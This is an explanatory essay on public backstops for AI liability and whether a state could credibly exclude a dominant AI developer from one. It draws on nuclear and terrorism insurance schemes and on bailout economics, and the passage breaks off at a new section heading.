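# Whether a State Could Credibly Exclude a Dominant Frontier AI Developer from a Public Backstop

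## What a public backstop for AI losses is, and what exclusion would mean

A public backstop is a state's commitment to cover losses above what private insurance and the industry concerned can pay. The state can insure the insurers (reinsurance) or promise to pay damages on companies' behalf (indemnity). The United States has had such a backstop for nuclear accidents since 1957 and another for terrorism since 2002. Several researchers now want one for artificial intelligence, because a failure in a single widely used model could cause losses larger than any insurer will accept.

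A state that offers such cover has good reason to attach safety conditions, because a company that expects someone else to pay for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. The conditions need penalties, and the last resort is exclusion, which means refusing a developer entry to the backstop, ending its cover, or denying its claim after a loss because it broke the conditions. The threat is weakest against a dominant developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models and whose sudden failure would seriously harm the economy or national security. Such a company may believe that the state could not accept the consequences of excluding it. Whether it is right depends partly on exactly what the state would be refusing.

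### How the nuclear and terrorism schemes divide a loss

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to draw private money into nuclear power and to make sure that accident victims would have a fund to claim against. The act caps what reactor operators owe for an accident and splits that amount into layers. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures for large commercial reactors:

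| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Second | Operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme, about $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same operators, up to 5% more | about $0.75 billion |
| Above the cap (about $16.3 billion) | Congress decides | No set amount |

Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident somewhere in the industry, and they owe no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full sum would take over six years. If victims need the money sooner, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can ask Congress to advance it and recover it from the operators later with interest. The text of the act, in OpenJurist's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, grants the NRC that power. It also commits Congress to do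 whatever it finds necessary to compensate the public fully for damage above the cap, but doesn't name a source of funds.

For large reactors, the state has promised no fixed sum of its own. It guarantees the operators' payments and can advance cash. Beyond the cap, it has made a commitment that no accident has yet tested. The worst American accident, the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, cost insurers about $71 million according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, well within the first layer. Fukushima in 2011 better indicates what the top layer might have to cover. Damages there passed $90 billion, and the Japanese government had to step in.

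The terrorism scheme is a reinsurance programme. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers roughly $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and insurers then began excluding terrorism from commercial policies. Congress feared that construction and property deals would stall, and in 2002 it passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains how the programme would pay. The Treasury Secretary must first certify an event as an act of terrorism. The government pays only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in the year. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. If total insured losses exceed $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers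 that have met their deductibles pay for the excess.

An insurer with $1 billion in eligible premiums that owes its customers $700 million after a certified attack pays the first $200 million alone. The Treasury pays $400 million of the remaining $500 million, and the insurer pays the other $100 million. The Treasury can later recover federal money through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of customers who never bought terrorism cover. It must do so, at 140% of the sums concerned, if the industry's own payments fall below a threshold, which is $58.7 billion for 2026.

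No event has ever triggered the TRIA programme, which expires at the end of 2027. It needs frequent renewal, whereas the nuclear act runs to 2065. The House passed an extension by 373 votes to 15 on June 29, 2026. On September 28 the Senate passed its own bill, which would extend the programme to 2034 (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills differ in detail, with the House bill raising the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029 (Real Estate Roundtable, *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*). A terrorism insurance bill was on the House's list for a vote on December 8 (Newsroom America 2026, *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings*), so the renewal was probably not yet law by then.

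### Proposals for an AI backstop

The United States has no backstop for AI losses, and no other country appears to have enacted one. China has come closest to a state policy on such losses, with measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier for businesses to get, but these support the insurance market without promising to pay its largest losses. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) would incidentally reach a few AI cases, because it can cover cyber losses from a certified act of terrorism. An attack that terrorists carried out with an AI model might qualify, but a model failing by itself would not, because certification requires a person who meant to coerce the public or the government.

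Private insurers offer little cover for AI losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses and introduce it in stages.

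Two earlier plans go into more detail on design. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (April 2025) proposed three tiers. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. Stetler wants to use "adaptive eligibility criteria" for much of the regulation, so exclusion is part of the design from the start, because a developer can fail to meet the criteria.

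Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a government indemnity programme that leaves out insurers. Any developer that trains a model above a set threshold of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Trout prefers indemnity to reinsurance because it lets the government act directly on the incentives of the company creating the risk. The fee would be based on the estimated danger, and neither American precedent makes a careful attempt to do this. The nuclear indemnity fee depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely.

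It is hard to price the danger of a model that hasn't been trained yet, and the developer knows more about it than the government does. Trout proposes regularly surveying experts, including developers, under a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict everyone else's, and they earn the most for answers that turn out more common than the group predicted. If most others answer honestly, a respondent does best by answering honestly too. Developers would still gain by understating risks, so Trout suggests leaving each company's estimate out of the calculation of its own fee. The revenue could fund safety research. The plan sets heavy fines for collusion in the survey, but it has no penalty for a developer that trains a model without paying and no procedure for removing a participant.

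*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent plan, has contributors from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is mainly a programme for building a private insurance market, which it says could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030. It says that extreme losses, such as those from biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of control over an AI system, will probably need other institutions. These might include a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds (which pass losses to investors), special liability rules and government backstops. It also stresses that the market is concentrated, with three model providers behind more than 80% of deployments. This concentration makes a backstop attractive, but it also makes each of those providers hard to exclude.

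All these plans concern liability, meaning what a developer owes to people it has harmed. The dispute over OpenAI's remarks in November 2025 concerned a different kind of backstop, a public guarantee for the loans that pay for data centres and chips. Such a guarantee pays lenders when a borrower defaults, even if the cause is only weak sales. It creates moral hazard by encouraging developers to build too much, whereas a liability backstop encourages them to take too little care. Excluding a developer from a loan guarantee would raise its borrowing costs but leave no accident victim worse off. However, a damages bill large enough to bankrupt a developer would also trigger any guarantee on its debt, so a state that had given one would stand to lose money if the company failed.

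### Three forms of exclusion

Refusing entry is the easiest form of exclusion when the developer is a newcomer, because the state takes nothing away. But the leading developers' systems are already widely used. If a scheme created now were compulsory, refusing one of these developers entry would interrupt a working service, just as ending its cover would.

A state that ends cover before any loss has to act on a breach while the models still work and nobody has been harmed. A model trained and released under valid cover may also cause damage a year after that cover ends, so the contract has to specify whether cover depends on the date of training, release or injury. Otherwise, the developer and the state could disagree about whether exclusion had taken effect.

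Denying a claim means refusing payment when the sums are largest and the victims are known. Private insurers routinely deny claims over broken conditions, but the nuclear scheme offers almost no example of this because Congress designed it to pay. After a severe release of radiation, operators must waive most of their legal defences. If an operator fails to pay its share of the second layer, the NRC may pay on its behalf and then pursue it for the money. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, that payment gives the government a lien, a legal claim, on all the operator's property. An operator that can afford to repay but has not done so within 120 days of notice faces a 30-day suspension of its licence, and then possibly the loss of it. These penalties are severe, but they do not reduce the victims' compensation.

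### Compulsory and voluntary cover

A reactor operator must have cover to hold a licence. If the cover proves inadequate, the NRC may suspend or revoke the licence, and an indemnified reactor keeps its indemnity for as long as it runs. The law leaves little room for a reactor to run without protection, so excluding an operator means shutting it down.

TRIA puts the obligation on insurers, who must offer terrorism cover. Federal law does not require their customers to buy it, and a building whose owner declines can stay open. If an AI scheme followed this pattern, exclusion would withdraw the state's promise to pay but let the developer keep operating. The developer could still cause harm, and the people it harmed could collect only what the developer itself had.

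What exclusion means depends largely on the model of backstop, and some proposals do not choose one clearly. CSIS calls for a Price-Anderson-style backstop in its recommendations and a TRIA-style one in its list of judgments. Stetler's plan is compulsory at the bottom tier, where the state would contract with insurers. To exclude a developer, the state would have to decline to reinsure its policies. Insurers might then drop the developer, leaving it unable to meet the duty to insure. Stetler hopes to avoid "predictive licensing regimes", but a duty to hold insurance that only some companies can get works much like a licence. Exclusion under Trout's plan would have a narrower effect because the fee attaches to training runs. A developer that the programme refused presumably could not train its next model but could keep serving customers with its current one. This would make the threat easier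 to carry out, since the economy would avoid an immediate stoppage, but it would also leave the existing model in service whatever the breach had been.

Voluntary cover can become compulsory in practice. CSIS points out that business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that cannot prove they have insurance, and its best example comes from shipping. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so most tankers could no longer unload Iranian oil, and Iran's exports plummeted without any navy having to stop a ship. But the comparison overstates the threat to an AI developer. Ports had long made insurance a condition of entry, whereas customers of OpenAI and Anthropic already buy from them even though their cover is small relative to their possible liabilities,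 so losing a voluntary backstop would leave a developer roughly where it is today.

### What the state would be protecting

After a disaster, a government may want to ensure that victims are compensated and that any hospitals, banks or armed forces that depend on the developer's models can keep using them. It may also want to protect the company's existing owners and lenders from losing their money. A single rescue payment can do all three, so these aims are easy to confuse, but the case for each is different, and only the owners and lenders had any say in how carefully the company behaved.

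The nuclear rules already separate compensating victims from protecting owners. When the government pays a defaulting operator's share and takes a lien on its property, victims get their money and the owners bear the debt. The Department of Energy can also punish the contractors that run its nuclear sites without withdrawing anyone's cover. It may indemnify them for their entire liability, which the law limits to $16.6 billion per accident, but it can still fine them for safety violations, and employees and directors who knowingly and wilfully break the rules face criminal penalties. The weakness is that civil fines for non-profit contractors cannot exceed the management fee under the contract, which is small compared with the liability the government has taken on.

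Neither arrangement addresses rescue by another route. Suppose a model failure causes $60 billion of damage, and the government denies the claim after finding that the developer had broken its safety conditions. The developer cannot pay and is days from bankruptcy. The government then lends it the money, buys new shares on generous terms, or pays years in advance for military contracts. The exclusion formally stands, but the shareholders and lenders keep most of their money.

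To be credible, an exclusion must therefore leave the developer's owners and lenders expecting nothing from the scheme and no rescue outside it. The state can still pay victims directly and reclaim the money from the developer, and it can keep the models running if it can do so without saving the shareholders. In Trout's view, however, governments "cannot credibly commit" to letting a critical sector fail or to leaving disaster victims without relief, so they carry the risk with or without a formal scheme.

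## Why a promise not to rescue is hard to keep

Trout's claim that governments cannot credibly commit to refusing a rescue applies a result that economists have known since the 1970s, called time inconsistency. The best policy to announce in advance can stop being the best one to carry out when the time comes. This problem arises when the people a state hopes to influence act first and can predict how it will respond. An AI developer is in that position because it decides how much to spend on safety long before the state decides whether to let it fail.

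### The flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, use the example of a flood plain to explain the problem. Suppose society is best off if nobody builds houses on the plain, but once houses stand there, dams and levees are worth their high cost. If people knew the government would never build these defences, no rational person would live there. But people know that if enough of them build houses, the government will protect them. So unless a law prohibits it, they build, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the dams and levees.

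When the government decides about the dams, people have already decided to build the houses, so it ignores the effect that the expectation of dams had on those decisions. This happens even though nobody makes a mistake and the government considers the whole future and wants what the public wants. Kydland and Prescott insist that its officials need not be "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require a conflict of interests between citizens.

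The mathematical version has two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures the welfare of society. The public's first decision depends partly on the policy it expects later, so x₁ depends on π₂. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the government does what is best in each period, taking past decisions as given and assuming that it will choose in the same way in future. A government that chooses π₂ like this treats x₁ as fixed. A government that could choose π₂ in advance, and stick to it, would also take account of this term:

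(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first bracket measures how much the expected later policy changes people's early behaviour. The second measures how much that behaviour matters to society, both directly and through its effect on later behaviour. The consistent policy is the best one only if one of the brackets equals zero. For an AI backstop, x₁ is the developer's care and π₂ is the state's decision about a rescue. Moral hazard is likely to make the first bracket large, and the damage a careless developer could do is likely to make the second large too.

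Time inconsistency doesn't defeat every promise. Kydland and Prescott's other simple example is patents. Once somebody has invented something, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, yet few people would propose cancelling patents, since that would discourage later inventors. An inventor can go to court to enforce a patent, but nobody has a matching right to insist that a state let a company fail, and the company itself will be asking for a rescue.

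### The exclusion threat, step by step

The state first announces that it will refuse to pay for a developer that has broken its safety conditions. The developer then decides how much care to take. If a disaster follows, the state has to decide again whether to refuse. The announcement doesn't bind the state at that point, so a sensible developer considers what the state will want to do. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes the same reasoning among flood victims. They know that governments have helped after past floods, so they may dismiss a promise of no more bailouts as "cheap talk".

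A threat is credible if the other side expects the threatener to carry it out, either because doing so will be in its interest when the time comes or because it will no longer control the decision. The invented numbers below illustrate why the threat of exclusion can fail this test. "Refusing" here means that the state excludes the developer and doesn't rescue it by another route.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
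|---|---|
| Cost of taking care | $3 billion a year |
| Chance of a disaster without care | 2% a year |
| Chance of a disaster with care | 1% a year |
| Damage to society from a disaster | $1 trillion |
| Owners' loss if the state refuses a rescue | $500 billion |
| Cost to the state of refusing (disruption) | $400 billion |
| Cost to the state of rescuing (money) | $100 billion |
| Cost to the state of rescuing (future carelessness it encourages) | $150 billion |

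Care lowers the chance of a $1 trillion loss by one percentage point, so it is worth $10 billion a year to society, over three times what it costs. It is worth less to the owners, who cannot lose more than their company is worth. If they were certain that the state would refuse, care would save them 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion a year. That is still more than the $3 billion it costs. If they think the state will rescue them with probability q, the yearly saving in billions of dollars falls to:

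5 × (1 − q)

This is more than $3 billion only if q is below 40%. The developer will therefore be careful even if the state leaves its owners some hope of a rescue, as long as they think refusal is at least somewhat more likely than not.

After a disaster, however, refusing would cost the state $400 billion and rescuing would cost it $250 billion, even counting the bad example that a rescue sets, so the state rescues the developer. The developer can work this out in advance, so it expects a rescue with certainty (q = 100%). Taking care would then save the owners nothing, so they don't pay for it, and the chance of a disaster stays at 2% a year despite the threat.

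The state would do better if it could bind itself to refuse a rescue. Society would then pay $3 billion a year for care and face a 1% annual chance of losing $1.4 trillion (the damage plus the disruption), for an average cost of $17 billion a year. When everyone expects a rescue, society faces a 2% annual chance of losing $1.1 trillion, which averages $22 billion a year. These totals leave out the $150 billion for future carelessness, because the higher chance of disaster already reflects it. A binding refusal therefore saves an average of $5 billion a year. But ministers have to decide on the day of the disaster, when refusing costs $150 billion more than a rescue, even after counting future carelessness.

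A real developer would not know the state's costs so precisely, so q would be its own estimate of the chance of a rescue. If it thought there was a 70% chance that the disruption would cost the state less than a rescue, it would put q at 30% and take care. The threat fails when refusing would visibly cost the state more than a rescue, which is more likely with a dominant developer than with a small one. A state might also change these costs in advance, for example by preparing replacements for the developer's models.

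### Companies that fail together

Much of the later theory comes from banking, particularly after the 2008 rescues, and deals with several companies taking risks at once. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models banks that choose how much short-term debt to take on. More debt lets them grow faster but leaves them without enough cash in a crisis. The government can help by lowering interest rates, but this helps every borrower, including those with projects that should never go ahead. Much of the cost is therefore the same whether one bank is in trouble or fifty, so the government will intervene only when many are.

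This gives banks a reason to copy one another. A bank that gambles alone gets no help if it loses, while a cautious bank surrounded by gamblers gives up profits to prepare for a crisis that the government will soften anyway. Farhi and Tirole write that "it is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." When the banks can choose which risks to take, they choose the same ones so that they fail together. Standard finance theory predicts the opposite, because an investment that pays off when others are losing money is especially valuable.

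Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), as summarised by Farhi and Tirole, reached a similar conclusion by another route. In the 2007 model, if one of two banks fails, the survivor can profit by buying it, but if both fail, the government rescues both. The banks will match their risks if a joint rescue is worth more to them than the chance of buying a failed rival. Several small failures can therefore bring about the same rescue as one large one. This "too many to fail" problem extends the better-known idea of "too big to fail", which describes a company whose collapse would do so much harm that people expect the state to prevent it.

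Acharya and Yorulmazer's argument transfers to AI more easily than Farhi and Tirole's basic model, which relies on a form of help that the government cannot aim at particular companies. A backstop pays claims developer by developer, so a state could refuse one and pay another. But refusing one would be easy only if the other was still working and could take over its customers. If the leading developers all relied on the same flawed safety method and their models failed in the same month, nobody could take over, and excluding all of them would stop the service altogether. A developer can therefore make its own exclusion less likely by taking the same safety shortcuts as its rivals. In later work (2008), Acharya and Yorulmazer compared rescuing failed banks with paying healthy ones to take them over. Both have similar effects once a crisis has begun, but paying the healthy banks gives every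 bank a reason to avoid taking the same risks as its rivals.

Neither model depends on banks being large. *Does Size Matter?* (Dávila and Walther, 2019) examines what size adds, deliberately assuming that the failure of one bank of size ten does no more harm than the failure of ten banks of size one. Size still matters because only a large bank can change the government's policy by its own choices. It knows that borrowing more will bring a bigger rescue, so it borrows more. Small banks then expect bigger rescues and borrow more too, which encourages the large bank to borrow still more. The worked example above treated the $400 billion cost of refusal as fixed, but a dominant developer could raise it, for instance by getting its models into more hospitals and government offices than it would otherwise have found profitable.

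A government can rescue an industry without rescuing every company in it. Philippon and Wang (2021), in *Let the Worst One Fail*, accept that no government will let most of its banks collapse, but argue that this settles only the total size of the rescue, not how the government divides it. If banks that did better than the median receive more than those that did worse, each bank will try to avoid finishing in the bottom half. The government can keep a promise to divide the money this way because it spends the same total whoever receives it. In their basic model, this makes banks as careful as they would be if the government could commit to any policy.

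The result depends on healthy banks being able to take over the failed banks' work. Once banks differ in what they do and whom they serve, replacing one becomes costly, and each bank knows that the government will be reluctant to let it fail. Philippon and Wang still find a way to produce careful behaviour in this case, but it requires larger payments and works only if the better performers can block any change that takes away the support they were promised. With a handful of AI developers, the scheme would depend heavily on how quickly and fully customers could replace one company's models with another's. A contest also does little if all the leading companies perform equally badly, since a low standard is then enough to avoid last place.

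### Regulation in place of a threat

Kydland and Prescott's remark about a law against building houses suggests another solution. If the government can stop people building on the plain, it never has to decide whether to protect them, and it doesn't matter that nobody would have believed its threat to leave them unprotected. Chari and Kehoe developed a version of this idea for bailouts in a model circulated in 2010 and published in 2016. In their model, companies behave well only if bad results sometimes lead to wasteful liquidations. The government is tempted to step in when it sees this waste, and companies that expect it to do so have less incentive to behave well. According to Keister's summary in *Bailouts and Financial Fragility* (2010), a government that could commit to no bailouts would get the best achievable outcome, and one that cannot may improve matters by regulating private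 contracts in advance.

In Farhi and Tirole's model, regulation can completely replace the missing commitment. The government requires each bank to hold a minimum amount of cash or, equivalently, limits its short-term debt. If every bank has enough cash to survive a crisis, the government has no reason to rescue them by lowering interest rates. If regulation is expensive, the government should focus on the banks it would be most tempted to save, taking into account the cost of supervising each one. A subsidy for holding cash would backfire by letting banks grow larger and making rescues more likely.

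In the worked example, suppose that a law could force the developer to spend the $3 billion on care while leaving the state free to rescue it. Society would then face a 1% chance of losing $1.1 trillion, and its average cost, including care, would be $14 billion a year. This is less than the $17 billion under a binding refusal, because the state gets the same care without the disruption that refusing a rescue would cause after a disaster.

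Keister makes a more general case against binding a government to refuse. In his model, investors can withdraw their money from banks early, and a bailout insures those who stay. Without that insurance, each investor has more reason to withdraw when others seem likely to do so. A ban on bailouts can therefore cause a run, and when crises are sufficiently rare, the ban always leaves people worse off than leaving the government free to choose. The best policy in the model is to allow bailouts and tax short-term debt, which removes the incentive to rely too heavily on bailouts. An AI developer's lenders and business customers might also leave at the first sign of trouble if they knew the state could not help, although Keister's model is about bank deposits and doesn't show how likely this would be.

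Regulation can replace the threat of no rescue only as far as the state can observe what it wants to regulate. In Farhi and Tirole's model, the government can observe how much cash a bank holds. Philippon and Wang focus on the part of a bank's caution that rules cannot enforce, which they say always exists because of off-balance-sheet deals and delays in information. Rules also cannot enforce much of a developer's care. An inspector can confirm that a company ran a required test, but will find it harder to tell whether its engineers looked seriously for problems the test was not designed to find. The company's incentive to take this kind of care still comes from what it expects to lose after a disaster.

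Regulation also needs penalties other than exclusion. A state that can enforce its rules only by excluding the developer faces the same problem earlier, because the company's failure would still disrupt everyone who relied on it. Smaller penalties avoid this problem. If a developer in the example was certain that inspectors would catch it neglecting safety, a fine of slightly more than $3 billion a year would be enough to change its behaviour, even if it expected a rescue. If inspectors caught it only half the time, the fine would have to be slightly more than $6 billion. Either fine would be large, but a state could collect it without putting the company out of business.

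### A reputation for refusing

The worked example treats the disaster as a single event. A state that expects to face many such decisions might refuse a rescue today, at great cost, so that other companies believe its threats later. The example partly accounts for this with the $150 billion it assigns to future carelessness. A careless developer costs society $7 billion a year (the $10 billion benefit of care minus its $3 billion cost), so $150 billion is about 21 years of carelessness by one company, or seven years by three. Reputation would change the state's decision only if the $150 billion figure rose above $300 billion, the difference between the cost of the disruption and the money spent on a rescue.

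Farhi and Tirole worked out when reputation can restrain a government. In their model, the public doesn't know whether the central bank is tough and would never arrange a rescue, or is inclined to give in. A rescue reveals that it is inclined to give in, and banks then take more risks. To avoid this, a central bank that would like to rescue may imitate a tough one. It will do so if the public already thinks it fairly likely to be tough and if it values its reputation more than the rescue. However, the benefit of a rescue grows with the size of the banks in trouble, while the value of the reputation stays the same however much is at stake in the present crisis. Concern for reputation therefore prevents small rescues but not large ones.

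This weakens the reply considerably for a dominant developer. A state might build a record by excluding a dozen small AI companies, but a government secretly willing to rescue the largest one would have excluded the small ones too. The largest developer therefore could not learn from that record whether it would be rescued.

Repetition also works best when cases are frequent. If three dominant developers each ran a 2% risk of disaster a year, one would occur about every 17 years. Few of the ministers who bore the consequences of a refusal would still be in office to benefit from it. A state's reputation might carry over from banking, where crises are more frequent, but that would hardly help the United States. Cochrane and Seru describe American financial rescues since the failure of the bank Continental Illinois as the same story repeated on a larger scale each time, with the government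 breaking many of its post-2008 promises in 2020. Companies that knew this history would already believe in an implicit guarantee, meaning a rescue that people widely expect although no law or contract promises it. One more rescue would teach them little, so the state would have little reputation left to protect. It could still surprise them by refusing, but it would have to endure the full disruption before it gained anything.

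The reaction to a rescue can be much harsher in Chari and Kehoe's model. As Farhi and Tirole describe it, a single rescue can shift everyone to the worst set of expectations, and fear of this keeps the government from making a first exception. That would make a rescue far more expensive than in the worked example. But this depends on companies concluding from one rescue that all later promises are worthless, and a government would have good reason to explain why its latest case was unique.

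### Deliberate vagueness

Central banks have traditionally refused to say which banks they would rescue. They call this creative or constructive ambiguity, and they hope that banks that cannot count on help will be more careful. The worked example seems to support this reasoning, since the developer takes care as long as it puts the chance of a rescue below 40%.

Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, found that such a policy can be justified by its costs and benefits if the central bank can commit itself. The central bank's best policy is then often a mixed strategy, in which it rescues only some of the failing banks that meet its conditions, as if by drawing lots. Similarly, in the example, a state that could bind itself to rescue the developer with a probability just below 40% would still get a careful developer and would avoid some of the disruption.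 The average cost to society would be about $15.8 billion a year, compared with $17 billion if the state always refused.

But a promise to draw lots is as hard to keep as a promise to refuse. Suppose the disaster has happened and the state has drawn "refuse". It still faces a choice between losing $400 billion and losing $250 billion, and it has the same reason as before to choose the rescue. In Freixas's model, the lottery disappears when the central bank cannot commit. The central bank takes the cheaper option in each case, and the banks arrange their finances to get as much as they can from it.

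Keeping the policy secret doesn't solve this, because companies can estimate their odds of rescue from past cases. Freixas cites a study by Goodhart and Schoenmaker (1995) of 104 failing banks around the world, in which the authorities rescued 73 and liquidated 31. In the worked example, a developer that assumed it had the same 70% chance of rescue would not pay for care. Its true chance would probably be higher, since the sample included banks whose failure would not threaten a national economy. Freixas concludes that when a bankruptcy would cost society too much, the best policy is to rescue the bank with certainty, and that in practice ambiguity gives way to "too big to fail" for sufficiently large banks.

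Vagueness may be more effective when the state doesn't know what it will do. Nosal and Ordonez (2016), in *Uncertainty as commitment*, start from the fact that governments at the outbreak of a crisis often cannot tell whether one bank has a problem or the whole system does. A government may wait to find out, and the delay harms the weakest banks. Each bank therefore tries not to be among the weakest, even though the government has promised nothing and will eventually intervene if the crisis spreads. Because this needs no commitment, it is a better answer than a policy of secrecy. But Dávila and Walther note that the effect is weakest for large banks, and the same would probably be true of a dominant AI developer. If hospitals and government offices lost the models they relied on, the state would know within hours that the problem extended beyond one company.

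## What makes an AI developer too important to exclude

In the worked example, refusing a rescue cost the state $400 billion in disruption. A real government would have to estimate this cost of refusal, which is the harm it would suffer if it let an excluded developer fail or stopped using that developer's models. Agencies and businesses would lose a service, and shareholders, lenders and suppliers would lose money. The harm from losing the service depends on substitutability, or how quickly and fully customers could switch to another developer's models.

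### Dependence among agencies and businesses

The American government is making itself more dependent on AI developers. In June 2026 the White House ordered national security agencies to adopt advanced commercial models faster, Asianet Newsable reported. The order will make whichever developers the agencies choose harder to exclude, unless the agencies also keep a second supplier ready. Military users have fewer alternatives than most customers because a model usually needs security approval before it can handle classified work. The Pentagon had difficulty replacing Anthropic's Claude in 2026.

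Business use is concentrated too. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues found that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, an average of about 27% each. But market share is a poor measure of dependence. A law firm that drafts letters with a model can write them without it for a week. A hospital that uses the same model to read urgent scans may have to send patients elsewhere within hours, even if it pays the developer less than the law firm does. A state would need information that a developer's revenue and user numbers don't provide: what work would stop, how long people could do it without the model, and whether customers had tested a replacement.

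### Shares, debt and computing contracts

Developers order computing power years in advance, so their suppliers and the suppliers' lenders depend on their survival. In November 2026, Fortune reported on a securities filing by Anthropic in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The OpenAI figures below come from a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, from the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The bond figure comes from Reuters' November 2026 article *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

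| Exposure | Amount | Who would lose first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's future spending commitments (November 2026) | About $895 billion | Suppliers of computing and infrastructure |
| OpenAI's spending commitments over eight years (January 2026) | About $1.4 trillion | Microsoft, Oracle and other suppliers |
| Borrowing to build data centres for OpenAI (late 2025) | Almost $100 billion | OpenAI's partners, then their lenders |
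| Bonds that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue in 2026 | Over $300 billion | The cloud companies' shareholders, then bondholders |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. They are also much larger than the developers' revenues. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate its commitments equal about 13 years of sales. Warren calculated that OpenAI would fall $300 billion short of its commitments even if it met its own sales forecasts. Her calculation starts in 2028, and including the $90 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027 would reduce the gap to about $210 billion. However, she also assumes that OpenAI could spend all its revenue on these contracts.

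If a developer failed, its suppliers would lose only part of the value of its contracts, because they could sell the computing power to other customers. If Anthropic failed and its suppliers could resell its computing power at prices 30% lower, they would lose about $270 billion over several years, and less if they could cancel data centres they hadn't yet built. But the failure of a leading developer might make other customers cut their orders, and prices could then fall much further.

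The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of it was more likely to spread. OpenAI's contracts illustrate the circularity. In 2025 it agreed to buy large amounts of computing equipment from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, while Nvidia promised to invest $100 billion in OpenAI in stages. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, which had committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If OpenAI failed, a supplier that had invested in it would lose both its investment and a major customer. The opacity also makes exclusion harder, because a minister who cannot tell which lenders are exposed may choose a rescue out of caution.

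Stock market losses would affect people who have never used the developer's models. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that the biggest technology companies spent roughly $800 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026. It cites economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that AI investment could total $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, about 3.6% of the American economy. Rising AI shares have also increased consumer spending, although the richest tenth of families own about 85% of the country's stock wealth. Before refusing to rescue a leading developer, a government would therefore have to consider the risk of slower growth as well as the losses of the company's investors.

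### When companies can expect a rescue

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines whether AI companies have reason to expect government help after a disaster. For that expectation to be reasonable, the disaster must be large enough to force an emergency response, and the government must consider the industry important enough to the economy or national security to support afterwards.

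Trout thinks the possible disasters are certainly large enough, at least until experts can rule out more of the risks they warn about. These include criminals using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and AI agents causing critical infrastructure to fail. He also thinks the industry is increasingly likely to meet the test of importance, since administrations of both parties have come to see it as critical to the country's future. But that judgment is about the whole industry, and a government might consider AI essential and still let one developer fail if the others could do its work.

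Trout also gives some reason to doubt that help would come. In what he describes as a cursory check, he found that the companies responsible for the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico seem to have received little public charity. They did rely on the government's emergency services and funds, even if they ultimately paid the money back. This is limited evidence about a dominant AI developer because BP, the main company responsible, remained solvent, so the government never had to decide whether to let it collapse.

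A disaster might also produce a backlash. Trout argues that anyone who expects an AI accident to bring harsh new regulation should think a bailout less likely, because the two are to some extent mutually exclusive. Leicht argues similarly in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that AI developers are already unpopular, and that a bailout would be unpopular enough to damage the White House that provided it. Public anger would make it easier for a government to deny a developer's claim. But it would not restore the models a hospital had lost, so a government might regulate the company severely and still pay to keep it running.

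### The dispute over a federal backstop in November 2025

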